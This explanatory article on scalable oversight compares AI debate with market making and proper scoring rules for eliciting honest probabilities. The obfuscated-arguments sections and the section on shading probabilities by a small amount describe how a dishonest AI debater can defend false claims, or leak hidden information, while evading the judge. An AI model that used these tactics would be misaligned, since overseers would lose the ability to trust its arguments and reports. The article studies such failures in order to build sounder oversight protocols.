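# Scoring predictions instead of judging arguments: market making and outcome-based scoring as alternatives to AI debate

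## What debate asks for and how predictions are scored

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer or check for themselves. Suppose a model trained on decades of weather records gives an 80% chance of rain in Bergen tomorrow afternoon, and that it rains on about four in five of the days when the model gives that figure. If a resident who knows no meteorology asks why the figure is 80% and not 60%, the model can write her a paragraph about pressure and wind direction. She cannot tell whether the paragraph supports 80%, and it may have little to do with how the model arrived at the number.

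The trainer of such a model could reward it for convincing the resident, or could wait a day, see whether it rains, and reward the model according to how much probability it put on what happened. AI debate, perhaps the best-known proposal for supervising systems that know more than their supervisors, rewards models for being convincing. Market making, outcome scoring and related methods instead reward a forecaster for stating good probabilities and do not require it to give reasons.

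### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents see the same question, each state an answer, and then take turns making short statements. A judge reads the exchange and decides who won, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, and each agent trains to maximise its own chance of winning. The judge is a human, or a weaker model standing in for one, and the verdict is the training signal. After training, the model can answer questions without a debate.

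The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrate it with a question about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge starts to favor it. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge sees only this single line of argument, not a full list of considerations for and against every destination. That may be enough, because each agent has reason to attack the weakest point in the other's case.

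How well debate works in practice depends a good deal on the judge. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people judged claims about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments before and after reading a debate, and their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. When weaker language models judged, there was no comparable gain in most settings, and in some the debate made them less accurate.

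In all of these cases the judge has only statements to go on, so a debater's knowledge helps only if the debater can turn it into statements the judge can follow. In the Bergen case, an honest debater has a good estimate but no statement that would move the resident from 60% to 80%, and a rival who says 30% can write an equally fluent paragraph. Irving and colleagues gave an extreme example, in which two agents cannot usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever reveals the coin.

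### Two ways of knowing

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on a project that tested debate with human debaters and judges, largely on physics problems. Their working hypothesis was that people can know things in broadly two ways, by reasoning step by step about implications, as in logic or computation, or by learning from data and generalising, as in pattern matching. Debate checks step-by-step reasoning but has no direct way to check knowledge learned from data. The hope had been that much of what a model learns from data would also be supported by some argument, perhaps an enormously long one, in which a human could follow each step.

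This is a working hypothesis, and the distinction is not sharp, since a physicist who solves a problem uses both. But Barnes and Christiano make a good case that the gap matters. They think human experts are justified in being 90% confident of an answer far more often than they can write, in a reasonable length of time, an argument that would show a layperson that 90% is right. An expert reasons with concepts that the layperson lacks, and often trusts those concepts because of long experience. In an example from the discussion under their post, someone who has worked through many physics problems may feel that one approach will turn messy and another will come out clean, but may have no argument to show a judge. Irving and colleagues had already listed a similar worry in 2018, that sophisticated arguments will depend on concepts the judge cannot understand.

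Unarguable knowledge is what a model knows by generalising from data but cannot justify to the judge in steps the judge can check. The model's 80% for Bergen is a clear example.

### Obfuscated arguments

Knowledge that debaters cannot argue for can make debate more dangerous, not just less useful than its proponents hoped. Barnes and Christiano found that a debater with the wrong answer can exploit this by giving an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a few flawed steps that neither debater can locate. Even if both debaters know the conclusion is false, the honest one cannot point to the mistake and can at best tell the judge that each step has some small chance of being wrong.

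Their example is the question of whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, has any prime factors other than itself. A computer can quickly show that the number is composite by running a primality test, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and no known algorithm can find them efficiently. So both debaters know that the answer is yes, but neither can name a factor.

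The debater on the right side, whom Barnes and Christiano call Honest, reports that a test T finds RSA-2048 composite. Honest backs the test with a two-step proof that a lemma L is true and that L implies T is always right about composites. Dishonest replies by picking a number X and claiming that RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X and none larger than X. Together these claims imply that RSA-2048 has no factors at all. At least one of them must be false, but Dishonest has chosen X so that both debaters find the two claims about equally likely, and Honest cannot say which is false. If Honest could always tell which side of X to object to, it could repeat the question with a new X in the middle of that side, and after about two thousand halvings it would have factored the number.

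Dishonest can make the same accusation against Honest, claiming that some step in Honest's proof is wrong and that it cannot tell which. The two positions look much alike to the judge, because in each case one debater vouches for a long argument and the other insists that it contains a mistake somewhere. The difference is that a few steps of Dishonest's argument would fail a check and none of Honest's would. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restates the example with many intervals instead of two, which makes the problem easier to quantify. If a debater cuts the range into a million intervals and claims that each contains no factor, at most two of the million claims are false. A judge who follows the debate into one random interval will almost certainly find no error. A judge who could check every interval would not need a debate,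 since each side could write out its entire proof.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a careful judge. Honest could argue that mistakes in proofs about primality tests are much easier to find than factors of huge numbers, so failing to find a mistake in such a proof is stronger evidence that the argument is sound than failing to find a factor. They use the example as a simple illustration of a problem they met in messier forms. As far as they could tell, it was possible to construct obfuscated arguments, indistinguishable from honest ones, for all of the physics questions they had been studying.

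The general method needs no cryptography. To defend a false claim F, a debater picks a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". Because F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false, the conditional if A is true and A otherwise. By choosing the next statements carefully, the debater can split each assertion in two again, so that one of four assertions is false, then one of eight, and after ten rounds one of 1,024.

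Irving and colleagues proved that, with optimal play, debate lets a judge who can perform only quick checks settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and no limit on time. The proof places no limit on the debaters' computing power, so Honest could factor RSA-2048 and name the interval. A trained model has limited computing power and relies on learned shortcuts instead. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that these shortcuts may answer a question in very few steps, while a version that a human could check might be about as long as the model's entire training data. Honest cannot write that version out. The shortcuts also don't help it search the opponent's argument, which has a quite different structure, so Honest can tell that the conclusion is wrong but not where the argument fails. Barnes and Christiano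 concluded that, with bounded debaters, a judge can essentially trust only those conclusions that the honest debater could verify with its own computing resources.

Prover-estimator debate partly addresses the difficulty of finding the flaw in an argument by having the opponent assign probabilities to the argument's steps instead. This raises the question of how to score those probabilities.

### Proper scoring rules

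The resident of Bergen can look at the model's record, so she doesn't seem to need its reasons. But the record helps only if she scores it sensibly, and some natural ways of scoring it give badly misleading results.

Suppose the resident gives a model r points if it rains, where r is the probability of rain the model reported, and 1 − r points if it stays dry. If the model's own estimate is an 80% chance of rain, its expected score is 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r. This rises with r, so the model gets its highest expected score by exaggerating and reporting that rain is certain.

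Training debaters to maximise their chance of winning also teaches them to overstate their confidence. Barnes and Christiano ran into this when their debaters disagreed about probabilities. If the right probability for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, the dishonest debater looks better 98 times in 100. Barnes and Christiano fixed this by replacing wins with a proper scoring rule.

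A proper scoring rule pays a forecaster for a stated probability, and the expected payment is highest when the forecaster states its real belief. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) gives several such rules and notes that weather and economic forecasters have used them widely and successfully.

The log score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who reports probability r for rain receives ln r if it rains and ln(1 − r) if it does not. Both are negative when r is between 0 and 1, and the best possible score is zero. A sponsor who dislikes negative payments can add a constant to every score. Neither this nor multiplying by a positive constant changes which report has the highest expected score.

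The quadratic score, also called the Brier score after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, penalizes a forecaster by the squared difference between the forecast probability of rain, r, and the outcome. The forecaster scores −(1 − r)² if it rains and −r² if it does not.

The proof that the log score rewards honesty takes a few lines. Let p be the forecaster's real belief that it will rain, and r the number it reports. Its expected score is

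p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r).

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives p/r = (1 − p)/(1 − r), which holds only when r = p. The second derivative, −p/r² − (1 − p)/(1 − r)², is negative for every r between 0 and 1, so r = p is the only report that maximizes the expected score.

The algebra is even shorter for the Brier score, whose expected value is −(r − p)² − p(1 − p). The forecaster controls only the first term, which reaches its maximum of zero when r = p.

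Here is what a model that really believes in an 80% chance of rain should expect from various reports:

| Reported chance of rain | Expected log score | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.693 | −0.250 |
| 0.60 | −0.592 | −0.200 |
| 0.80 | −0.500 | −0.160 |
| 0.95 | −0.640 | −0.183 |
| 1.00 | minus infinity | −0.200 |

Both columns peak at 0.80, the forecaster's belief, but the two scores penalize certainty differently. The Brier score penalizes reports of 0.60 and 1.00 equally, because both are 0.2 away from the belief. The log score has no lower limit, so a forecaster who reports 1.00 scores negative infinity if the afternoon is dry. On the 98% claim from the debates, overstating confidence lowers the expected score. A forecaster who believes 98% expects a log score of about −0.098 for reporting 98%, against −0.184 for reporting 99.99%.

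The table also shows how much the model's experience improves its score. A forecaster who knows nothing about Bergen and reports 0.50 scores −0.693 whatever the weather does. The model averages −0.500 if its 80% forecast is sound, which is 0.193 higher, even though it gives the resident no reason she can follow. A scoring rule therefore rewards knowledge that debate had no way to reward.

Hanson's version of the result assumes that the forecaster is risk-neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average payment, and that it has no separate stake in whether the event happens. A forecaster who sells umbrellas, for example, has a stake in whether it rains. The payment must also wait for resolution, the event that settles the answer used to score the prediction. For Bergen, resolution is tomorrow evening's rain gauge reading.

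### Market scoring rules

A sponsor who wants to draw on more than one forecaster could pay each by the log score, but would then pay repeatedly for the same information. If ten forecasters all report 0.9 because they read the same bulletin, the sponsor pays ten times for the information in it. The sponsor would also be left with several estimates instead of one.

Hanson's solution is the market scoring rule, which always displays one current probability that anyone may change. Whoever changes it receives the score of the new probability and pays the score of the one it replaced. Under the log version, a forecaster who moves the probability of the true answer from r to r′ nets b ln(r′/r), where b is a constant the sponsor picks to set the size of the stakes.

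This preserves the incentive to be honest, because a new forecaster's report cannot change the score of the previous forecast. She therefore maximises the difference by maximising her own score, and the proof above shows that she does this by reporting what she believes. A forecaster with nothing to add can leave the number unchanged and score zero.

Take three forecasters, Ada, Ben and Cleo, and let b = 1. The sponsor opens the question at 0.5. Ada has no information and leaves it there. Ben moves it to 0.7, Cleo moves it to 0.9, and then it rains.

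Ada receives ln(0.5/0.5) = 0.

Ben receives ln(0.7/0.5) = 0.336.

Cleo receives ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.251.

The payments sum to 0.588, which is ln(0.9/0.5). The 0.7 drops out because Cleo's payment subtracts the score that Ben's payment added. The sum telescopes in this way for any number of reports. When s(r₁) − s(r₀), s(r₂) − s(r₁), and so on are added, every term cancels except the last score and the opening one. The sponsor therefore pays for the total improvement from the opening report to the final report, however many forecasters produced it. If the sponsor had instead paid Ben and Cleo separately for their improvements on 0.5, the total would have been 0.336 + 0.588 = 0.924.

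If the afternoon stays dry, Ben owes 0.511, Cleo owes 1.099, and the sponsor collects 1.609. Cleo's loss is large because she moved the estimate a long way in the wrong direction. If she believed the chance of rain was 0.9, she was still right to make the move, because her expected gain was 0.9 × 0.251 − 0.1 × 1.099, or about 0.116.

The sponsor can lose at most b ln N on a question with N possible answers that opens with equal probabilities on all of them, according to *A New Understanding of Prediction Markets Via No-Regret Learning* (2010). For a yes-or-no question, that is 0.693b. The average loss is usually smaller. If 0.9 is a fair closing estimate, the sponsor in the example pays 0.588 nine times in ten and collects 1.609 the tenth time, for an average loss of 0.368. *LOPMM* (2026) derives the general formula for this average, which is b times the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard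 measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between closing and opening prices. The average loss is therefore proportional to the information the forecasters have added.

The honesty guarantee has a condition that will be important for AI systems. *Complexity of Combinatorial Market Makers* (2008) states the guarantee for a forecaster who is risk-neutral and myopic, meaning it maximises its reward for the present step and ignores later ones. If Ben expects another turn after Cleo, he might do better to post a misleading number now and profit by correcting it later. The same condition appears in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026), where AI agents trade under the log rule with £1,000 each. A myopic, risk-neutral trader keeps buying or selling until the price equals its own belief.

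### What to score a prediction against

The arithmetic above assumes the answer is known. A rain gauge provides it for Bergen, but a supervisor who wants to know whether a research plan is safe has no such measurement. Scoring predictions about the plan requires a substitute for the answer, and there are three candidates.

A prediction can be scored against the judge's final belief. In Evan Hubinger's 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*, one model predicts what a human will think about a question at the end of a procedure, while a second model looks for text that would change the human's mind. A prediction can also be scored against a later event in the world, such as whether it rains, which is outcome scoring. A third option is to score it against the report of another forecaster who knows more. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable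 Outcomes*, pay most participants according to the prediction of the last one, who has seen all the earlier reports.

The proof of honesty also applies to each of these, with one change. When the target is itself a probability q, such as a judge's final belief or another forecaster's report, the log score for a report r becomes q ln r + (1 − q) ln(1 − r), and the best report is the forecaster's expected value of q. A model that assigns 90% probability to a plan being safe, but expects the judge to end up at 30%, maximises its expected score by reporting 30%.

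## The case for requiring an argument

Suppose a model rates each of ten research plans as 90% likely to be safe, and nine of them turn out to be safe. On this evidence the model is well calibrated, and a proper scoring rule will reward it for that. But a supervisor using these ratings to choose which plans to run would know only that about one in ten was unsafe, not which one.

An argument might have helped. If one model has to explain why a plan is safe and another has to show where it isn't, the supervisor gets claims she can look up or test before she acts, without waiting for the outcome. She can also use an argument on a question unlike any the model has been scored on, where its good record may mean little. And she can learn what might go wrong, whereas a report that the plan is 90% likely to be safe leaves out what happens in the other 10% of cases. If a model recommends a plan because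 of its consequences, Barnes and Christiano want it to tell people what those consequences are.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give an example from software. One model writes a large change to a program, and a second model claims that a particular function returns the wrong value on a particular input. The first model traces the function through that input. The second objects to one step of the trace, a call to a library, and the first cites the library's documentation. The second replies that the company's live system runs a different version of the library. A human can then settle the dispute by checking the version number, without reading the rest of the code. If the second model had only given a 70% chance of a bug, the human would still have to read the whole change.

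Defenders of debate can accept that models are often uncertain and that debaters should say so. But they need a way to include probabilities in an argument without rewarding debaters for exaggerating.

### Scoring the debaters

In Barnes and Christiano's debate format, each debater stated a set of claims and could object to the other's. The debate then moved to one disputed claim, which the debaters broke down in the same way, and whoever won the last round won the debate. Debaters can shift the meaning of an early statement once they see where the debate is heading. To prevent this, the rules let an opponent question a saved copy of the debater who made the statement, and the copy did not know which part of the argument the debate had reached.

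This last rule favors overconfident debaters. When the honest probability is 98%, a debater who says 99.99% beats one who says 98% in 98 cases out of 100. The opponent's best reply is then to say 99.999%, whatever the evidence supports.

The fix is to score each debater by how strongly the outcome favors its probability over its opponent's. Barnes and Christiano describe this informally as the amount of evidence for one debater over the other. The score is the logarithm of the probability the debater gave the actual outcome divided by the probability its opponent gave it. Each true claim now adds ln(0.9999/0.98), or about 0.02, to the dishonest debater's score, and each false claim subtracts ln(0.02/0.0001), or about 5.3. Over 100 such claims, the debater gains about 2.0 from the true ones and loses about 10.6 from the false ones. Hanson's market scoring rule would pay a trader the same amounts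 for moving a price from 98% to 99.99%.

Probabilities for single claims are not always enough. In the factoring example, the honest debater finds each of its opponent's two claims about RSA-2048 50% likely. Those answers alone seem to imply a 25% chance that both claims are true, although the debater knows that one must be false. Barnes and Christiano therefore ask debaters to condition each answer on the earlier ones. The honest debater can then give the first claim 50%, and the second 0% if the first is true.

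A harder problem is that somebody has to supply the outcome. In these debates, the judge supplies it at the bottom of the argument, where the disagreements can be tiny. In two honest arguments that Barnes and Christiano mapped out, the largest disagreement at the bottom was between roughly 100% and 96%. If the honest debater says 99.9% and its opponent says 96%, the honest debater scores higher under the evidence score only if the judge is more than about 98.9% sure of the claim. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident, which they thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

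### Prover-estimator debate

Scoring removes the reward for exaggeration, but an honest debater still has to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument. Prover-estimator debate removes this requirement. One model, the prover, answers a question and breaks its answer into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only assigns each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover must then show that one of the estimates is wrong.

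1. The prover answers yes or no, and the estimator states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw turns this probability into a yes or a no, and the prover receives a very small payment if the draw matches its answer.
2. The prover says whether the estimator's current probability is too low, too high or about right. It then splits the current claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims. These form a joint distribution, so the estimator can say, for example, that exactly one subclaim is false without saying which.
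4. A second random draw from this distribution marks each subclaim true or false, and a rule fixed in advance combines the marks into a verdict on the current claim. The rule might be that every subclaim must be true, or that a majority must be. If the prover said "too low", it receives the verdict (1 for true, 0 for false) minus the estimator's earlier probability. If it said "too high", it receives the reverse, and if it said "about right", it receives nothing. The estimator receives the negative of whatever the prover receives.
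5. The prover picks one subclaim, which becomes the current claim, and the next round begins. In the last round a human judgment takes the place of the random draw.

The payment in step 4 is a bet at the estimator's odds. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 40%, then gives the subclaims probabilities that together imply 70%. A prover who said "too low" expects to gain 0.3 times the stake. The estimator can avoid such losses only by keeping its probabilities consistent from one round to the next, and its probabilities in the last round have to agree with the human.

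Now suppose a dishonest prover claims that RSA-2048 has no factors. It divides the candidates for the smaller factor into ten intervals, each equally likely to contain it, and claims that every interval is empty. The estimator doesn't know where the factor is, so it gives each interval a 90% chance of being empty. It also states that exactly one interval contains the factor, and gives the main claim 0%. These estimates are consistent, so the prover earns nothing in this round. Next the prover picks an interval and bets that 90% is too low. If a human could check that interval immediately, the prover would gain 0.1 nine times in ten and lose 0.9 the tenth time, for an average gain of zero.

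Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can always find such numbers. Their method runs the prover against itself many times and, whenever the prover can tell the estimates from the truth, adjusts them to remove the difference. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not vastly more. The main restriction is that the computation grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each split, because the estimator has to represent every combination of true and false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore keep that number small and fixed.

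### Stability

An honest prover has a similar problem. Suppose it has a correct proof with 100 steps, all of which must hold. A dishonest estimator can give the theorem a probability of 0%, give every step 99%, and claim that exactly one step is wrong. These estimates are consistent, and the estimate for each step is off by only one percentage point. The honest prover can pick any step and bet that 99% is too low, but it stands to gain only 0.01, even though the estimator is completely wrong about the theorem.

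Brown-Cohen and colleagues rule such cases out by assumption. In words, small errors about the subclaims must not add up to a large error about the claim. In symbols, let z be the list of correct answers to the subclaims and M the rule that combines them. The split is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0 and every random list z′ with P(z′ᵢ ≠ zᵢ) ≤ ε for each subclaim i,

P(M(z′) ≠ M(z)) ≤ ρε.

The condition is demanding because the errors may be correlated in any way. In the 100-step proof, a 1% chance of error at each step can overturn the theorem with certainty, so ρ is 100. ρ is much lower for a claim that rests on a majority of published studies. If two thirds of the studies find that a drug works, a quarter of those favorable studies must be wrong before the majority disappears, since (2/3 − 1/2) / (2/3) = 1/4. So ρ is 4, and a 1% chance of error in each study can overturn the claim at most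 4% of the time.

The first of two results is that an honest prover that can answer every subclaim correctly, and whose splits are ρ-stable, can secure an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) in a debate of depth d, however powerful the estimator is. A lying estimator must eventually return to the truth or face the human judgment at the end. Because the stakes rise by a factor of ρ each round, the honest prover then gains more than it has lost in all earlier rounds.

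The second result applies to any prover, honest or not, and does not require stability. For each prover, some estimator with computation of the same order limits the prover's average payoff to at most its share of correct answers times 1/ρ^(d+1), plus a small error. A prover that is always wrong therefore earns almost nothing on average, even if its arguments are unstable and nobody can find the flaws.

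So without stability the protocol is still safe, in that dishonest arguments aren't rewarded, but it may be useless, because an honest prover with only unstable arguments may not be rewarded either. Trainers could at least detect this, since the prover's average payoff would fall below a known threshold. Even with stability, the payoffs are small. With ρ = 4 and a depth of five, the guaranteed payoff is 1/4,096 of the final round's stake, and with ρ = 100 it is one trillionth.

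The first preprint of this work had an error in its main theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities. The July 2026 version uses the probability of error on each subclaim separately, as above.

### Barnes's objection

Beth Barnes, whose post with Christiano had introduced the obfuscated arguments problem, commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's summary of the protocol in *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). She admired the technical work but did not think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She had never doubted that an overseer could stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and had always seen the difficulty as telling certain honest arguments apart from obfuscated ones. She thought the new protocol did not solve the examples in her original post.

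She also thought the stability condition was strong, because it excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including a proof that needs all its steps. She was commenting on the earlier definition, but the correction doesn't help much here. Under the corrected definition, a long chain of necessary steps has a large ρ instead of failing the condition outright, and a larger ρ means a smaller guaranteed payoff.

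Jacob Pfau, a co-author of a proposed safety case for debate, offered a test case in the same discussion. Two debaters argue over whether a textbook uses theorem Y to prove theorem X, and they can see the textbook's proof but the judge cannot. A dishonest debater can present a different proof that is also correct, so checking proofs will not settle the question. The honest debater has to appeal to what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau could not say what independent evidence for that would look like. This matters because independent evidence is the one source of stability that has been proved to work. If enough independent pieces of evidence support each basic claim, a majority vote over them makes the argument stable.

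Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment and said that past experiments on scalable oversight had been too weak to detect the problem. He added a requirement that her summary had left out, which is that an argument must not only be stable and reasonably compact but also consist of claims that the prover knows how to answer. Otherwise one could put almost any question into a mathematical form with plenty of independent evidence, and the stability would be worthless because nobody could evaluate the evidence. In reply to another commenter, he said that the estimator must have access to roughly what the prover knows, so the guarantee would not hold against a much stronger prover.

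I take this exchange to leave one empirical question open, which is how often true answers have stable arguments.

Barnes thought the debaters in her experiments might have built more stable arguments by relying more on independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and Irving say their paper does not settle how often this can be done.

A better protocol may not be able to go much further. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) treats the same class of stable problems without probability estimates. The first debater marks each subclaim true or false. The second debater computes how sensitive the conclusion is to errors in those marks, and wins at once if it is too sensitive. Otherwise, the second debater picks a subclaim at random, with weights from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

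Suppose the first debater says that 66 of 99 papers support a claim, when a majority do not. At least 17 of the 66 marks must then be wrong, so a random pick finds a false one about a quarter of the time. If the first debater had claimed only 50 of the 99, a single error could reverse the majority, and a random pick might find it only one time in 50. The measure of this sensitivity is equivalent to ρ. At depth d the second debater catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d, so for ρ = 4 and a depth of five it needs a few thousand repetitions. Checking every branch would take 99⁵ judgments, or about 9.5 billion.

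This protocol also gives stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. Its guarantees hold for each question, while those of prover-estimator debate hold only on average over many questions. Honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, whereas the estimator's winning strategy depends on the prover it faces.

Li and colleagues then prove that no protocol can do substantially better if it learns about human judgment only by asking for one verdict at a time. If the best available argument has sensitivity ρ at every step, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d verdicts. For long chains of necessary steps, that means checking nearly everything. They leave open whether the second debater could get further by using its own ability to answer the questions. That would be close to what Barnes hoped for, a protocol that recognizes when debaters would know which branch contains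 the flaw.

### Training the protocol

The theorems describe what happens when both models play well, but do not show that training will produce such models. Guan and Hou (2026) tested this in *When Debate Fails*, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages that often run to several thousand words. They turned each candidate answer into a claim to debate. The prover and the estimator both started as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger commercial models stood in for the human and judged the final claims by majority vote.

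Training ran for up to 100 rounds. The estimator trained on its Brier score in every round. The prover trained in every fifth round, using reinforcement learning on its debate rewards, with a penalty for drifting from the original model.

Neither model learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 0.6 with no upward trend, and its Brier score stayed noisy. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and it behaved much like the original model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better, and the largest took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the three-billion model, the subclaims became less relevant to the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% at every level even though it had access to the passage.

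Guan and Hou call this a mismatch between incentives and optimization. The protocol may reward good play, but the models receive that reward only through noisy verdicts on badly formed subclaims, and this signal is too weak for them to learn from. Guan and Hou describe the failure as structural rather than a matter of scale.

The diagnosis is plausible, but the experiment gives only limited support for the claim about scale. The authors list small models, shallow debates and weak supervision of the subclaims as likely causes. The prover was updated every fifth round, so it had about 20 chances to learn in a run of 100. The estimator also received a verdict on each subclaim, which the original protocol does not supply and which should have made its task easier. It still failed, which suggests that these models could not estimate such probabilities at all. The study included no obfuscated arguments,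 so it provides little evidence about the problem that the protocol was designed to solve.

### Weak judges

A simpler kind of debate, with stronger models and no training, gave better results. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had one model answer a question and defend its answer. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. They compared this with consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that gave the answer. They tested both on 976 programming problems and 120 visual reasoning puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check.

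The judge's score is macro-F1, which averages its performance at recognizing correct answers and at recognizing wrong ones, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The last column below gives the share of the judge's correct verdicts in which it worked something out for itself, first under consultancy and then under debate.

| Answering model and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 (points) | Judge checked for itself |
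|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% → 53% |

The last two changes are statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the first falls to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt. In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objection as something to test. In the two failures, the critic had no such advantage, and the judge often just summarized what it had been told.

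These results fit the case for argument rather well. Useful critics gave the judge something it could check, either an input on which the program failed or a puzzle example that the proposed rule got wrong. Debate cut the rate at which successful judges approved wrong answers by 7.3 to 10 percentage points. But an argument that the judge doesn't check is little better than a bare assertion, and the weaker judges checked less when they had a critic.

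Further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Debates that stopped after the critic's opening statement produced the same verdict as full debates 94% to 99% of the time. Elasky and colleagues caution that five pairings cannot establish a general law. They also say they have not shown that the benefit carries over to questions whose answers no program can check, which are the questions debate was proposed for.

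### What else a debate tells the judge

A debate can also reach the right verdict and still mislead the judge. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, consider a debater who argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe. The debater has many pieces of evidence to choose from and picks those that suggest neglected maintenance. The judge rightly concludes that the bridge is unsafe, but also forms a view about who is to blame, a question nobody debated.

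To measure this, the authors use an earlier debate protocol in which one debater goes through a computation step by step, stating the probability of each result, while an opponent can stop it and demand a check. The debater knows some hidden fact and shifts every probability up or down by a small amount Δ, depending on whether the fact is true. For small enough Δ, the opponent has no grounds for a challenge, and the debater wins about as often as an honest one. Yet the information in the record about the hidden fact grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps.

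The effect is slow in this setting. For the least sensitive computation it covers, the theorem guarantees an undisturbed verdict when the shading is below 1/2,400. At that size, a debate would need several million steps, up to a constant factor, before the guaranteed leak became large. The result is a proof about a single strategy and involved no model training. But the general point seems right, and it counts against requiring arguments. A debater who writes pages of evidence has much more room to choose what the judge comes to believe than a forecaster who reports one probability.

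As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues propose letting the opponent challenge a persistent lean over the last W steps as well as an error in any single step. The smallest lean the opponent can catch then shrinks in proportion to 1/√W. An unbiased debater with a true claim still wins at least 60% of the time, and one that leans by more than this threshold wins less than 1% of the time. However, the judge has more work to do, because it has to check the whole window.

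## The case for rewarding predictions of the judge's final belief

In Hubinger's market making, the judge only has to say what she believes after reading the arguments, whereas in debate she has to pick a winner. One model, the predictor, forecasts her belief, and another, the adversary, supplies the arguments. After training, the trainers keep only the predictor, which answers new questions with a probability and no argument.

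Rewarding predictions of the judge's final belief could save a great deal of her time. If an official needs a week to read the case for and against licensing a pesticide, a good predictor could tell her at the start of the week what she would conclude. It can use any method, including pattern recognition that it couldn't explain to her. But because it is predicting her opinion, it gets no reward for knowing something she would never come to believe.

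### The algorithm

*AI safety via market making* starts with yes-or-no questions. Training on a question Q goes like this:

1. The predictor reads Q and any arguments so far, and states the probability that the judge will finally answer yes.
2. The adversary reads the same material and writes a text meant to move that probability as far as possible, up or down.
3. The text joins the transcript, and the predictor states a new probability.
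4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing or a fixed number of rounds is up.
5. The judge reads all the adversary's texts and gives her own probability that the answer is yes.

Call the prediction in round t pₜ and the judge's final probability p\*. In every round the predictor is trying to forecast p\*, so the natural loss is the negative of its log score:

−[p\* ln pₜ + (1 − p\*) ln(1 − pₜ)].

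This is lowest when pₜ = p\*. The adversary's reward is the distance its text moves the prediction, |pₜ₊₁ − pₜ|.

The judge therefore has to answer only once per question. Between rounds, the predictor's next number replaces her reaction. This saves the judge's time, but if the predictor is wrong about how she will react, the adversary will also learn the wrong things about what persuades her.

In the last round there is no next prediction. If the trainers use reinforcement learning, they can use the judge's final belief instead, because the method needs only a number as a reward. If they want to compute how a small change in the adversary's text would change the prediction, they have to run the predictor once more, because they cannot differentiate through a human judge.

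Hubinger later amended step 2 so that the adversary can ask the predictor any question, not only Q. The adversary can then use the predictor's answers to smaller questions in an argument about a large one.

The trainers keep the predictor because the adversary's skills don't last. Once an argument works, the predictor learns to expect it, and the argument stops working. The adversary has to keep changing what it says, and Hubinger doubts the adversary would be much use for anything else.

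### Four rounds on one question

Suppose a water company wants to know whether a new pipe coating is safe, and its chief engineer is the judge. Early in training, a run might look like this:

| Round | Prediction | What the adversary adds | Adversary's reward | Predictor's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Laboratory tests found nothing leaching into the water. | 0.30 | 0.693 |
| 2 | 0.80 | The tests ran at 10 °C, and the coating softens above 20 °C. | 0.45 | 0.639 |
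| 3 | 0.35 | The company's buried pipes have never gone above 15 °C. | 0.35 | 0.864 |
| 4 | 0.70 | The manufacturer paid for the laboratory tests. | 0.00 | 0.611 |

The engineer reads all four texts and puts the chance that the coating is safe at 0.70. She had assumed from the start that the manufacturer paid for the tests, so the last text doesn't change her estimate. The predictor's loss in round 4 is the lowest possible on this question, but it isn't zero because the engineer remains unsure.

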